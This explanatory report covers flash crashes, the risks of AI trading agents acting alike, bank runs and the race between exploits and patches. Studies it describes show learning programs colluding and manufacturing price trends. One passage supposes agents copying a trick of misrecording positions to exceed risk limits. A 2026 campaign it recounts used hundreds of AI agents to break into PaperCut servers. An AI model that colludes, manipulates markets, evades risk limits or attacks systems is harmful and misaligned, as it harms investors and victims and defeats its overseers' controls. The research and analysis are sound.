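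Falling prices created a second loop. They triggered stop-loss orders, which added sellers, and automatic pauses, which removed buyers, so the next sale pushed prices down further. This loop did not depend on the 9% rule, and it continued in individual shares after the first loop had stopped.

The five-second pause broke the volume loop at the second step. No contracts could be traded, so there were no resales for the program to follow and no lower prices to set off more stop-loss orders. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction at a single price. In effect, the exchange held a batch auction of the kind Budish and colleagues later proposed as a permanent rule. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back.

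After falling for several minutes, the price began to recover within moments of the pause, although one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The fund's program kept running and sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000 and more than half the total, while prices were recovering. The size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself, because the market absorbed the larger part of it once buyers had returned.

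### Arguments over the cause

The joint report's emphasis on a single seller drew objections at once. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million that traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure is weak evidence, because a program designed to sell 9% of the volume will make up about 9% of it however much it sells. Both figures also compare one-way selling with a total that counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

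Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program only posted offers for buyers to accept, and so never forced the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that about half the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Nanex instead blamed floods of quotes and delays in the price feeds. The regulators had examined the floods of quotes and concluded that they were not a major factor.

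In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation over his alleged role in the crash. Sarao had modified commercial trading software to automate spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders think there are more sellers than there are. Prosecutors said that shortly before the crash he placed orders amounting to about $200 million in bets on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

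The futures regulator considered Sarao "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" that day. His orders may well have discouraged buyers when there were already too few. But the authorities dated his manipulation back to 2009, and the market did not crash on his other active days. Spoofing and the fund's sale were each at most one of several conditions that had to coincide.

### Whether fast traders made it worse

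Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data on this question because every trade in the E-mini carried an account identifier. They classified accounts by their trading over the three days before the crash. Accounts that bought and sold a lot but never built up large positions were classed as intermediaries, with the most active labeled high-frequency traders and the others market makers. The study then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price.

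On normal days, market makers tended to buy as the price fell, which cushions a fall. High-frequency traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell, and the price usually moved in their favor over the next second. Of the two groups, only the market makers changed their pattern during the crash.

The 2017 version of the paper presents this result neutrally. A 2011 version by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues was harsher, concluding that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made the market more volatile. The two conclusions are compatible, because a program that sells during small dips does little harm when plenty of others are buying but can deepen a crash once those buyers have gone. These programs could therefore take part in the runaway without malfunctioning or doing anything new.

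*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found little evidence that fast traders caused extreme price moves. On average, fast traders supplied liquidity during these moves, buying when others wanted to sell and selling when others wanted to buy. But they did this only for moves in single shares. When several shares jumped at once, fast traders demanded more liquidity than they supplied.

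A trading firm can absorb a fall in one share if the rest of its positions are safe, but when everything it holds is falling together, its risk limits require it to sell. Fast traders therefore seem least dependable in market-wide events like the one on 6 May, when they are most needed.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting up to 1.5 seconds in 74 individual Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010. They call the overall behaviour of fast traders ambiguous, but by their measure of who was buying and selling, fast traders made the falls significantly worse and slower traders helped support prices.

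### Thousands of crashes in under two seconds

In the months after the May 2010 flash crash, Nanex searched its records for smaller versions and found many. It defined a mini flash crash as a rise or fall of more than 0.8% in a share's price within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten ticks in the same direction before the price reverses.

Neil Johnson, a physicist, and colleagues including Nanex's founder applied this definition to US shares from 2006 to 2011 and counted 18,520 events, a dozen or more per trading day. Most were too short for a person to respond to. In a 2013 paper, they reported that the number of events rose sharply as the duration fell below human reaction times. They inferred that below about a second, markets shift from people and machines trading together to machines trading alone. In their model, programs that must act within milliseconds have fewer strategies to choose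 from, so they crowd onto the same side of the market more often and move the price abruptly.

*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) describes the 2013 paper as supporting the view that the events start with decisions made by machines. However, a short duration shows only that nobody intervened during the event. A person can decide to sell 80,000 shares and press a key, and the exchange's computers can carry out the order in a fraction of a second.

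The main rival explanation depends on a detail of US trading rules. Since 2007, an exchange has generally not been allowed to fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. The rule protects only the best price at each exchange, not the orders waiting behind it. A trader in a hurry can send an intermarket sweep order, promising to take the best prices elsewhere at the same time. The receiving exchange can then fill the order without checking prices at other exchanges.

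Suppose a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares. Exchanges A and B each have buyers for 500 shares at $10.00, and B also has buyers for 20,000 at $9.99. The trader sends an order for 500 to B and a sweep order for the other 9,500 to A. The first 500 shares on A sell at $10.00, and the rest sell to A's thinner list of lower bidders at $9.95, $9.90 and finally $9.80. The price on A falls 2% in milliseconds without any program reacting to another, even though buyers at $9.99 are waiting on B the whole time.

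In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) looked for this signature in 5,140 events from four especially volatile months (September to November 2008 and May 2010). They attributed 67.85% to sweep orders and another 4.64% to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, and could not classify the remaining 27.51%. In a typical example from October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, and the last 57 of the 58 trades carried the sweep-order mark. An earlier version of Johnson's paper had argued that the events were "not simply the product of some pathological regulatory rule".

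Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) tested the two explanations in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. They reasoned that feedback between programs should move the price in many small steps, while a large order should move it in one big jump. In about 60% of 5,529 events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In more than 40%, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. Shares with few waiting orders were the most vulnerable. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose order book was much fuller, had nine.

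These results undermine the argument that an event's short duration is evidence of a new regime, but feedback could still have contributed to some events. Braun and colleagues had timestamps only to the nearest second, and a third or more of their events had no dominant order. A sweep mark shows what kind of order a trader used, but not whether a person or a program sent it, or whether it was a response to another program. Golub and colleagues also chose the months with the most events, when large hurried orders were probably more common than usual.

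Older data fit neither explanation well. Gao and Mizrach studied US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in market quality in every year, including years when people did most of the trading. Apart from the financial crisis, breakdowns became less common after the rule that Golub and colleagues blame took effect. Their measure covers longer events than Nanex's, so the rule could have reduced large breakdowns while encouraging tiny ones.

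### Lasting damage

The crash of 6 May briefly erased about a trillion dollars of market value, but almost all of it came back within half an hour. It did not lead to a recession or a banking crisis. Exchanges could also undo the most extreme errors, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price. This did not help someone whose stop-loss order had sold at half the normal price.

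Whether this was a control problem depends on whose harm counts. That investor suffered serious harm within seconds, and no correction came in time. A wrong price would have had to last much longer than half an hour to harm the economy by bankrupting a sound company or cutting off its credit.

Mini flash crashes do even less damage, but the price may not recover. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost reversed after a single trade, while about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move after dozens of trades. Levine and colleagues, citing Golub's work, report that the affected share's spread across all exchanges was 142% wider in the minute after an event.

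Levine and colleagues suspect that small crashes can also help to start large ones. On 15 October 2014, US government bonds had a flash crash at 9:33 a.m., three minutes after the stock market opened, and an official inquiry found no single cause. Levine and colleagues counted 13 mini flash crashes in shares during those three minutes, compared with an average of 2.5 at the same time on the previous ten weekdays. They argue that programs detected the instability and moved money into bonds. But this evidence comes from one morning, and whatever unsettled the bond market may have unsettled shares first.

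Large flash crashes have continued, from various triggers. In April 2013 US shares lost and regained about 1% in three minutes after a false report on the Associated Press's Twitter account. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London entered a transaction incorrectly, and the main Swedish index fell 6.8% in five minutes.

On 7 April 2025, a false report of a 90-day pause in US tariffs sent share prices up sharply, but they fell back within minutes of a denial. On 10 October, a new tariff threat against China set off a fall in cryptocurrencies. Trading platforms automatically closed positions that traders had funded with borrowed money, which pushed prices down further and forced more closures, in a feedback loop like that of 2010. Over $19 billion worth of positions were closed within a day, and the market had no way to pause trading on all platforms at once.

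No one has shown that AI that learns played a part in any of these crashes. A false headline, a typing error or a fixed rule for closing positions is enough to explain how each of the later crashes began. In 2010 the programs acted quickly but did not adapt, and the fund's program was still following its 9% rule when the market recovered.

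## Trading agents that learn and act alike

The programs in these flash crashes followed fixed rules, so regulators could study those rules after a crash and set limits based on them. A trading system that learns changes its rules when they stop making money, so the behaviour behind one crash may be gone before investigators publish their findings. Systems that started with different strategies may also end up with the same one.

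### Adoption so far

Few financial firms let AI agents trade. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator published on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within set rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had agents that execute trades or planned to have them within a year.

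Two percent of 105 is about two firms. The survey counted firms rather than money, so one very large trader would barely change the percentage. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast.

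For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told a central bankers' conference in June (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The survey also leaves out retail investors, a growing number of whom connect an agent to their own brokerage account without needing a risk committee's permission.

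Agents can make firms act alike even when people make every final decision. If fifty fund managers ask the same model what an announcement means and get the same wrong answer, they may all sell on the same morning. Many firms also share suppliers. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey consider most important, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of such systems. When a supplier updates a model, many firms' behaviour may change on the same day without any of them deciding to change it.

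### Slow decisions, quick changes of strategy

Language models are too slow to compete on speed on an exchange, but an agent built on one can rewrite the strategy of a fast trading program. The program keeps trading in microseconds while the agent reads the news and the latest results and adjusts the program's settings or code every few minutes. Programmers take days or longer to do the same work.

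Suppose 100 firms each conclude from the same news that they should sell £50 million of shares, or £5 billion in total. If their managers reach this conclusion at different times over a week of London trading, the firms sell an average of about £2 million a minute. If their agents all revise their strategies and sell within the same ten minutes, the average is £500 million a minute, and buyers have ten minutes to turn up instead of a week.

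This happens only if the agents make the same trades. If half of them bought while the other half sold, most of their orders would cancel out. The danger from language models in trading therefore depends heavily on how similarly they make decisions.

### Errors that do not cancel

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this likeness. They split each agent's order, *a*, into two parts:

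*a* = *λ* · *G* + *r*

Here *G* is the gap between a share's true value and its price, and *λ* is how strongly the agent usually trades on that gap. The first part, *λG*, is corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value. The remainder, *r*, is non-corrective. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and an agent usually buys 1.5 shares for each dollar of gap. The corrective part is then 30 shares. If the agent actually buys 26, *r* is −4.

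The remainder need not be a mistake. The agent may have held back because the price had been falling or because it was short of cash. What matters for the market is whether other agents hold back at the same time. If *σ*² is the variance of one agent's remainder and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' remainders, then for *N* agents

variance of the average remainder = (1 − *ρ*) · *σ*² / *N* + *ρ* · *σ*²

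The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their individual quirks cancel. The second term does not contain *N*, so adding agents cannot bring the total below it.

Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to those figures.

| Number of agents | Variance with this correlation | Variance if agents were independent |
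|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000002 |

Adding agents beyond the first eight gives a market almost no more variety. A market with 10,000 of these agents has about as much variety as one with two independent traders.

The estimates come from an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that the gap between price and value explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. What was left was more closely correlated in pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability. A pair's average score explained 47% of the variation in correlation between pairs on one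 test and 58% on another. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

That last result suggests that the obvious remedy, having firms buy their models from different companies, would be only partly effective. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a component shared within a model family, one shared by all agents because they face the same circumstances, and one unique to each agent. Suppose each contributes a third of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 2/3, and two from different families have a correlation of 1/3. Mixing many families would only halve the floor. In the simulated markets, the main shared circumstance was that all agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Real firms start with different portfolios, which would weaken this link.

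The evidence that better models are riskier is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. A weak model may also answer erratically, which would lower its correlation with other models, so part of the trend could be a fall in random noise rather than a rise in shared error. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor depends on both *ρ* and *σ*², but their regression tested only the rise in correlation. If a better model raised *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved *σ*² from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.010.

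### The same agents with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade in a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each run, all the agents used the same model, and the other participants were "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents acted alike, but they were right, so their agreement corrected the price faster.

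In another version, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the agents still outperformed the noise traders. When all eight pieces claimed that the agents' estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high, the agents did worse than the noise traders. In a market of only agents, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times the gap in a market of only noise traders.

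The agents traded in the wrong direction because the commentary led them to misjudge the share's value. When the true value is $120, an agent that accepts the commentary estimates it at only about $92 to $96. At a price of $100, the share looks overpriced to the agent, so it sells, although the share is underpriced by $20. Every other agent has read the same commentary and also sells.

| Model | Shares traded per dollar of gap | Average pricing error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
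|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

With mixed commentary, all three models traded in the right direction every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three on general tests, did worst in both situations. But three models are too few to establish a pattern. The misleading commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so a model would do badly in this test just by following instructions well.

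The simulations were small, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. They included no better-informed traders, who in a real market would profit by buying what the agents were wrongly selling. Ross and colleagues did not vary the size of the population, so the floor in the formula is still a prediction for whole markets. The experiment does show that one false story can make a group of useful traders harmful without changing the traders themselves.

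False stories have already moved real markets, as a false report of a tariff pause did in April 2025. People disagree about such reports, and some wait for confirmation. If many agents use similar models and read the same news feeds, fewer may wait. But an agent can check a report against other sources within seconds, which the simulated agents could not do because they had no other sources.

### Less herding than people

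Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. Each participant received a private signal about whether an asset had a high or low value, saw how others had traded, and then decided what to do.

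Such an experiment tests for information cascades. Suppose the first two participants buy. The third has a discouraging signal but infers that the first two had encouraging signals, which together outweigh it, and buys too. Later participants learn nothing from the third purchase, because that person would have bought with either signal. If everyone reasons this way, a long run of purchases can reflect only two people's information.

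| | Financial professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on private information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the models did ignore their own signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that the models relied too much on private information and gave too little weight to the useful information in other people's trades. When the prompt explained how to maximise profit, the models followed others more often where that was the better choice, but they still tended not to.

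The models nevertheless shared a human quirk. They did well when a green signal meant a high value and a red one a low value. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, very few of the models' decisions were rational. Such a mistake would affect many agents at once, even if none of them copied another.

This difference between copying and thinking alike reconciles the two studies. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow others, and they deliberately leave aside the danger of many firms using similar models. Their agents received separate signals, while Ross and colleagues' agents read the same commentary.

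Suppose 1,000 agents trade without following one another. Each acts only on the signal it receives, and every signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 700 agents buy a good asset and 300 sell it, so the majority is right almost every time. If all 1,000 receive the same signal, they all buy or all sell, and the whole market is wrong 30% of the time. Agents that stick to their own information therefore make the market safer only if their signals differ.

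### Learning to collude

Agents can also learn that acting together is profitable. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a market with several speculators who know something about an asset that other traders do not. A single speculator would use this knowledge gradually, because large orders move the price and reveal it. Competing speculators would all earn more if they all held back, but each can gain by trading more aggressively than the rest, so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms buying faster equipment.

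Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs learned to hold back and earned more than they normally would under competition. Dou and colleagues write that this happened "without agreement, communication, or intent".

They found two ways it can happen. In a market with little random trading, the programs learn a price trigger. They trade cautiously as long as the price stays within its usual range. An unusually large move suggests that a rival has stopped trading cautiously, so they all trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out everyone's profits. The prospect of this punishment makes cautious trading the best choice for each program.

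In a market with a lot of random trading, collusion comes from a flaw in how the programs learn. A program of this type keeps a score for each strategy and updates it after each attempt. In simplified form,

new score = old score + *α* × (result − old score)

where *α* sets how strongly one result counts. Suppose aggressive trading earns £6 a round on average, with swings of £20 in either direction, while caution earns a steady £5. With *α* at 0.1, an unlucky loss of £14 cuts the score for aggressive trading from 6 to 4. That is now below the 5 for caution, so the program switches. It rarely tries aggressive trading again, and the score stays too low. A lucky gain of £26 would have raised the score to 8, but the program would then have gone on trading aggressively, and later results would have pulled the score back towards 6. Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect and good luck does not,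 and all the programs drift towards caution.

In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) labels the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make it harder to trade without moving the price and make prices less informative. The harm to other investors is a steady cost rather than a crash. The conduct is also hard to prosecute, since competition law mostly applies to agreements and there was none between the programs.

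### Planning a bubble together

The programs in that study reacted to current conditions. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper by the same group, studies programs that plan their trades by considering how they will affect later prices. The paper's market includes investors who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs who would normally bet against an overpriced asset but have limited funds. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* introduced this research to a wider audience in October 2026.

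Suppose a share is worth £10. The speculators buy together and push the price from £10 to £10.50, paying £10.25 on average. Trend-following investors see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to £11.50. The speculators then sell together as the price falls back to £10.50, receiving about £11 on average. They make 75p a share, mostly from the trend followers, and their selling can look like a sudden crash. The same method works in reverse, with a slump followed by a recovery.

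In 2010 a fund's program counted resales as demand, but nobody had created that misleading signal on purpose. Here the trading programs learn to create one because doing so is profitable. A fixed limit on order size would help only if it were tight enough to stop the programs from moving the price together, and each program's orders would look ordinary on their own.

Goldstein (2026) therefore argues that regulators cannot judge such algorithms one at a time. Each algorithm learns from a market that consists partly of other learning algorithms, so one that behaves well alone may behave differently when the others are trading too.

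No one has shown that this happens in real markets. The results come from programs that learn in a stylised market, and they depend on there being few informed traders. Real competitors enter, leave and change their methods, which makes a stable pattern harder to learn. Trend followers who kept losing money to the same trick might also learn to stop following trends. But agents built on language models would start with some knowledge of market manipulation, because their training data include a long history of it.

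### Copying after deployment

Agents may also become more alike after deployment. An agent that can see a teammate's work may copy whatever seems to get good results, even if that means breaking the rules. A firm that tested its agents one at a time would miss this.

That possibility makes the correlation in Ross and colleagues' formula, *ρ*, a less dependable measure of risk. They estimated it from models that answered separately. If agents can see each other's work, *ρ* may be low when a firm tests them and rise after deployment. With *σ*² at 0.021, a rise in *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.5 would lift the floor from 0.002 to more than 0.010.

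Rival firms do not normally show each other their agents' reasoning, so the most immediate danger is inside a single firm. Suppose one agent exceeds a risk limit by recording a position in the wrong category, and the firm's systems register the result as a profit. Other agents with access to the same records could adopt the trick within minutes. Keeping the agents' working notes separate would slow this down, but it would also stop the agents from sharing useful discoveries.

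### What central banks expect

Central bankers started to worry about this well before many firms had agents. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether wider use of AI models could harm financial stability. The committee watches for risks to the whole financial system. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of herding and of agents that converge on coordinated manipulation because their owners told them to maximise profit. Two months later, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee warned that advanced trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and amplify shocks.

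These were warnings about the future. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's tone has since become more urgent. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

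The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives part of the reason. The committee wrote that agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. But Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considers the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. The change in tone therefore reflects agents' capabilities more than their current use in markets.

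Breeden has suggested that developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and that regulators could consider market-wide limits that slow or stop trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

The Bank of England wants to learn more before deciding, so it has joined Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, in a simulation. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will have language models manage portfolios in an artificial market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will observe how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

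The rule-based managers are a valuable addition because Ross and colleagues compared their agents with traders who acted at random, and real investors sometimes all sell at once, which random traders never do. Firms with similar risk limits already sell together when prices fall, as fast traders did in 2010. If language models turn out to be no more alike than the rules they replace, the case for special restrictions will be weaker. Project Logos had not reported results by early December, and because it studies portfolio allocation, it may reveal little about agents that rewrite fast trading programs.

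### Faster deposit runs

Agents that manage ordinary people's money could affect banks as well as markets. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England committee warned that widespread use of agents could make deposits move faster, which might leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

People can already withdraw money very quickly in a bank run. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, or more than $1 million a second over a ten-hour day. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion the following morning, but regulators closed it first. The two sums together were more than four-fifths of its deposits. In 2008,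 Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days before it failed.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers also behaved alike. Many were start-ups with the same investors, who advised them to withdraw their money. About 94% of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. The bank could not borrow quickly enough to cover the withdrawals, partly because it had not prepared to move its collateral to the Federal Reserve at short notice.

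Suppose a bank has £20 billion in cash and can borrow another £60 billion within 24 hours. In the earlier definition of a control problem, *H* is the time until the bank runs out of cash, and *D* is the time it needs to raise more.

| Speed of withdrawals | Cash lasts (*H*) | Time to borrow (*D*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion a day | 48 hours | 24 hours | The loan arrives in time |
| £42 billion a day | About 11 hours | 24 hours | The cash runs out first |
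| £10 billion an hour | 2 hours | 24 hours | The cash runs out first |

The bank in the second row failed at human speed. Agents would make the third row possible by watching for bad news at all hours and acting on it immediately. They could also move the savings of people who would never have done it themselves. Banks depend on most customers leaving their money where it is even when another bank pays more. An agent instructed to find the best interest rate would move the money even without a panic.

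Several things limit how far this can go. Money moves only as fast as payment systems allow, and banks can cap the size of transfers. Customers whose deposits are fully insured have little reason to run, and their agents could take that into account. Faster borrowing would help as much as slower withdrawals. If the bank in the table had arranged its collateral in advance and could borrow within an hour, it would survive the first two hours of even the fastest run and could then draw on the £60 billion.

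A careful agent might also be better than a frightened customer at telling a sound bank from a failing one. Hansen and Lee point out that withdrawals from an insolvent bank are justified, and can impose useful discipline if people do not confuse that bank with healthy ones. The danger is greater when the information is false and every agent receives it at once. A forged report about a healthy bank could then cause withdrawals before the bank denied it, and the report could become true if the bank had to sell its assets cheaply to pay customers.

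Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. Such restrictions would slow a bank run, but they also make it harder for customers to move their savings to a bank that pays more, so banks have a commercial reason to call them a safety measure. The committee has noted that it is still unclear who should compensate a customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

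## The race between exploiting a software flaw and fixing it

A serious flaw in widely used software starts a race in which attackers try to break into computers before defenders can fix the flaw on all of them. AI is speeding up parts of both efforts, but it does little to speed up the defenders' slowest step, which is installing the fix.

### Two cycles side by side

An exploit is a working attack on a flaw, and a patch is a correction that removes the flaw.

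| Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|
| Discover the flaw, or hear that it exists | Discover the flaw, or receive a report of it |
| Study whatever the disclosure reveals | Write and test a patch |
| Build a working exploit | Release the patch |
| Use it on many machines | Install the patch on every machine |

One attacker can carry out every step in the left-hand column, while the steps in the right-hand column involve many people who don't answer to each other. The software's makers write the patch, but installing it is up to everyone who runs the software, from cloud companies to schools with one part-time technician.

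Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because it confirms that a flaw exists and shows roughly where it is. Researchers therefore usually report flaws privately and stay silent until the patch is ready, an arrangement known as an embargo. When the embargo ends, attackers start building exploits at the same time as users start installing the patch.

AI is good at finding flaws and at writing both exploits and patches, since a computer can quickly check whether they work. Installing patches is harder to speed up. Daniel Shechter, who runs the security company Miggo, says that patching at many companies requires many people, many changes and checks that nothing else breaks (reported in Stevens, 2026, *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*). Thapa and colleagues write that operators of critical infrastructure have to keep their systems running, get few chances to test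 changes and depend on old equipment. By Amdahl's law, writing patches faster saves little time if installing them still takes weeks.

Operators have good reason to be careful with updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and a given machine is still unprotected. Counting from the release of the patch,

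exposure window = days until installation − days until a working exploit

If the result is negative, the machine was never exposed. If the exploit came before the patch, the number of days until a working exploit is negative, which makes the window longer.

A flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, shows how soon an exploit can follow a patch. According to rfxn, a site about web-hosting security, cPanel published an advisory on 28 April 2026 and a patch about four hours later. A security firm published a working exploit 27 hours after the advisory, or about 22 hours after the patch. The table compares this with PaperCut and with two flaws in the programming language PHP, where the first recorded attack attempt came four days before the patch.

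| Working exploit appears | Patched after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 4 days after (PaperCut campaign) | Not exposed | 3 days | 26 days |
| 22 hours after (cPanel) | 2 hours | 6 days | 29 days |
| 4 days before (PHP, if the first attempt could have worked) | 5 days | 11 days | 34 days |

Faster exploits do the most harm to organisations that patch slowly. If an exploit appears 4 days after a patch is released instead of 30, an organisation that takes 30 days to install the patch goes from no exposure to 26 days of it, while one that installs it within a day remains unexposed. But if the exploit appears four days before the patch, even an organisation that installs the patch immediately is exposed for those four days.

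An exposed machine may still escape attack. If attackers have a 5% chance of reaching it on any given day, the risk of a break-in is 14% over a 3-day window and 74% over a 26-day window. Automation also raises the daily chance. If it rises to 50%, the risk over the 3-day window is 88%.

Attackers exploited several other recent flaws within hours or days. MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* describes one in online-shop software that they exploited within hours of its disclosure in March 2026. According to ctrlaltint3l's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) actively exploited by threat actors*, Amazon reported that groups linked to the Chinese state were equally quick to exploit React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in a popular web framework.

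Reports of how quickly flaws are exploited can count a probe as an attack. ELLIO, a threat-intelligence company, found mass exploitation of a flaw called wp2shell less than 48 hours after the patch was released. But of the 241 internet addresses involved, only 33 were then used to extract data or map the database, four to look for passwords or user roles, and two to try to create administrator accounts.

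### PaperCut, 27 August to 2 September 2026

The PaperCut campaign is unusually well documented because GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. All times in GreyNoise's timeline are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| 16:04 | A prompt asks the attacker for permission to continue |
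| 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents start the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | Total passes 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in; the total is at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations |

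On 31 August, the attacker and the AI took four hours to turn a public advisory into a working attack, which shows how quickly they adapted. The 26 seconds show how quickly the agents acted during an initial burst. At that pace they would have reached all 440 servers in about 17 minutes, but the main campaign took 31 hours, an average of about 14 servers an hour.

The agents also adapted during the attack. At 17:15 on 1 September they automatically found and fixed a bug in their own operation, and the campaign continued. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the agents had a memory that let later runs use what earlier ones had worked out. GreyNoise told SC Media that nearly all the tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions.

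Prompt patching would have prevented all of these attacks, because PaperCut released the patch four days before the first one. It would not have helped everyone, since SC Media notes that other attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the patch came out.

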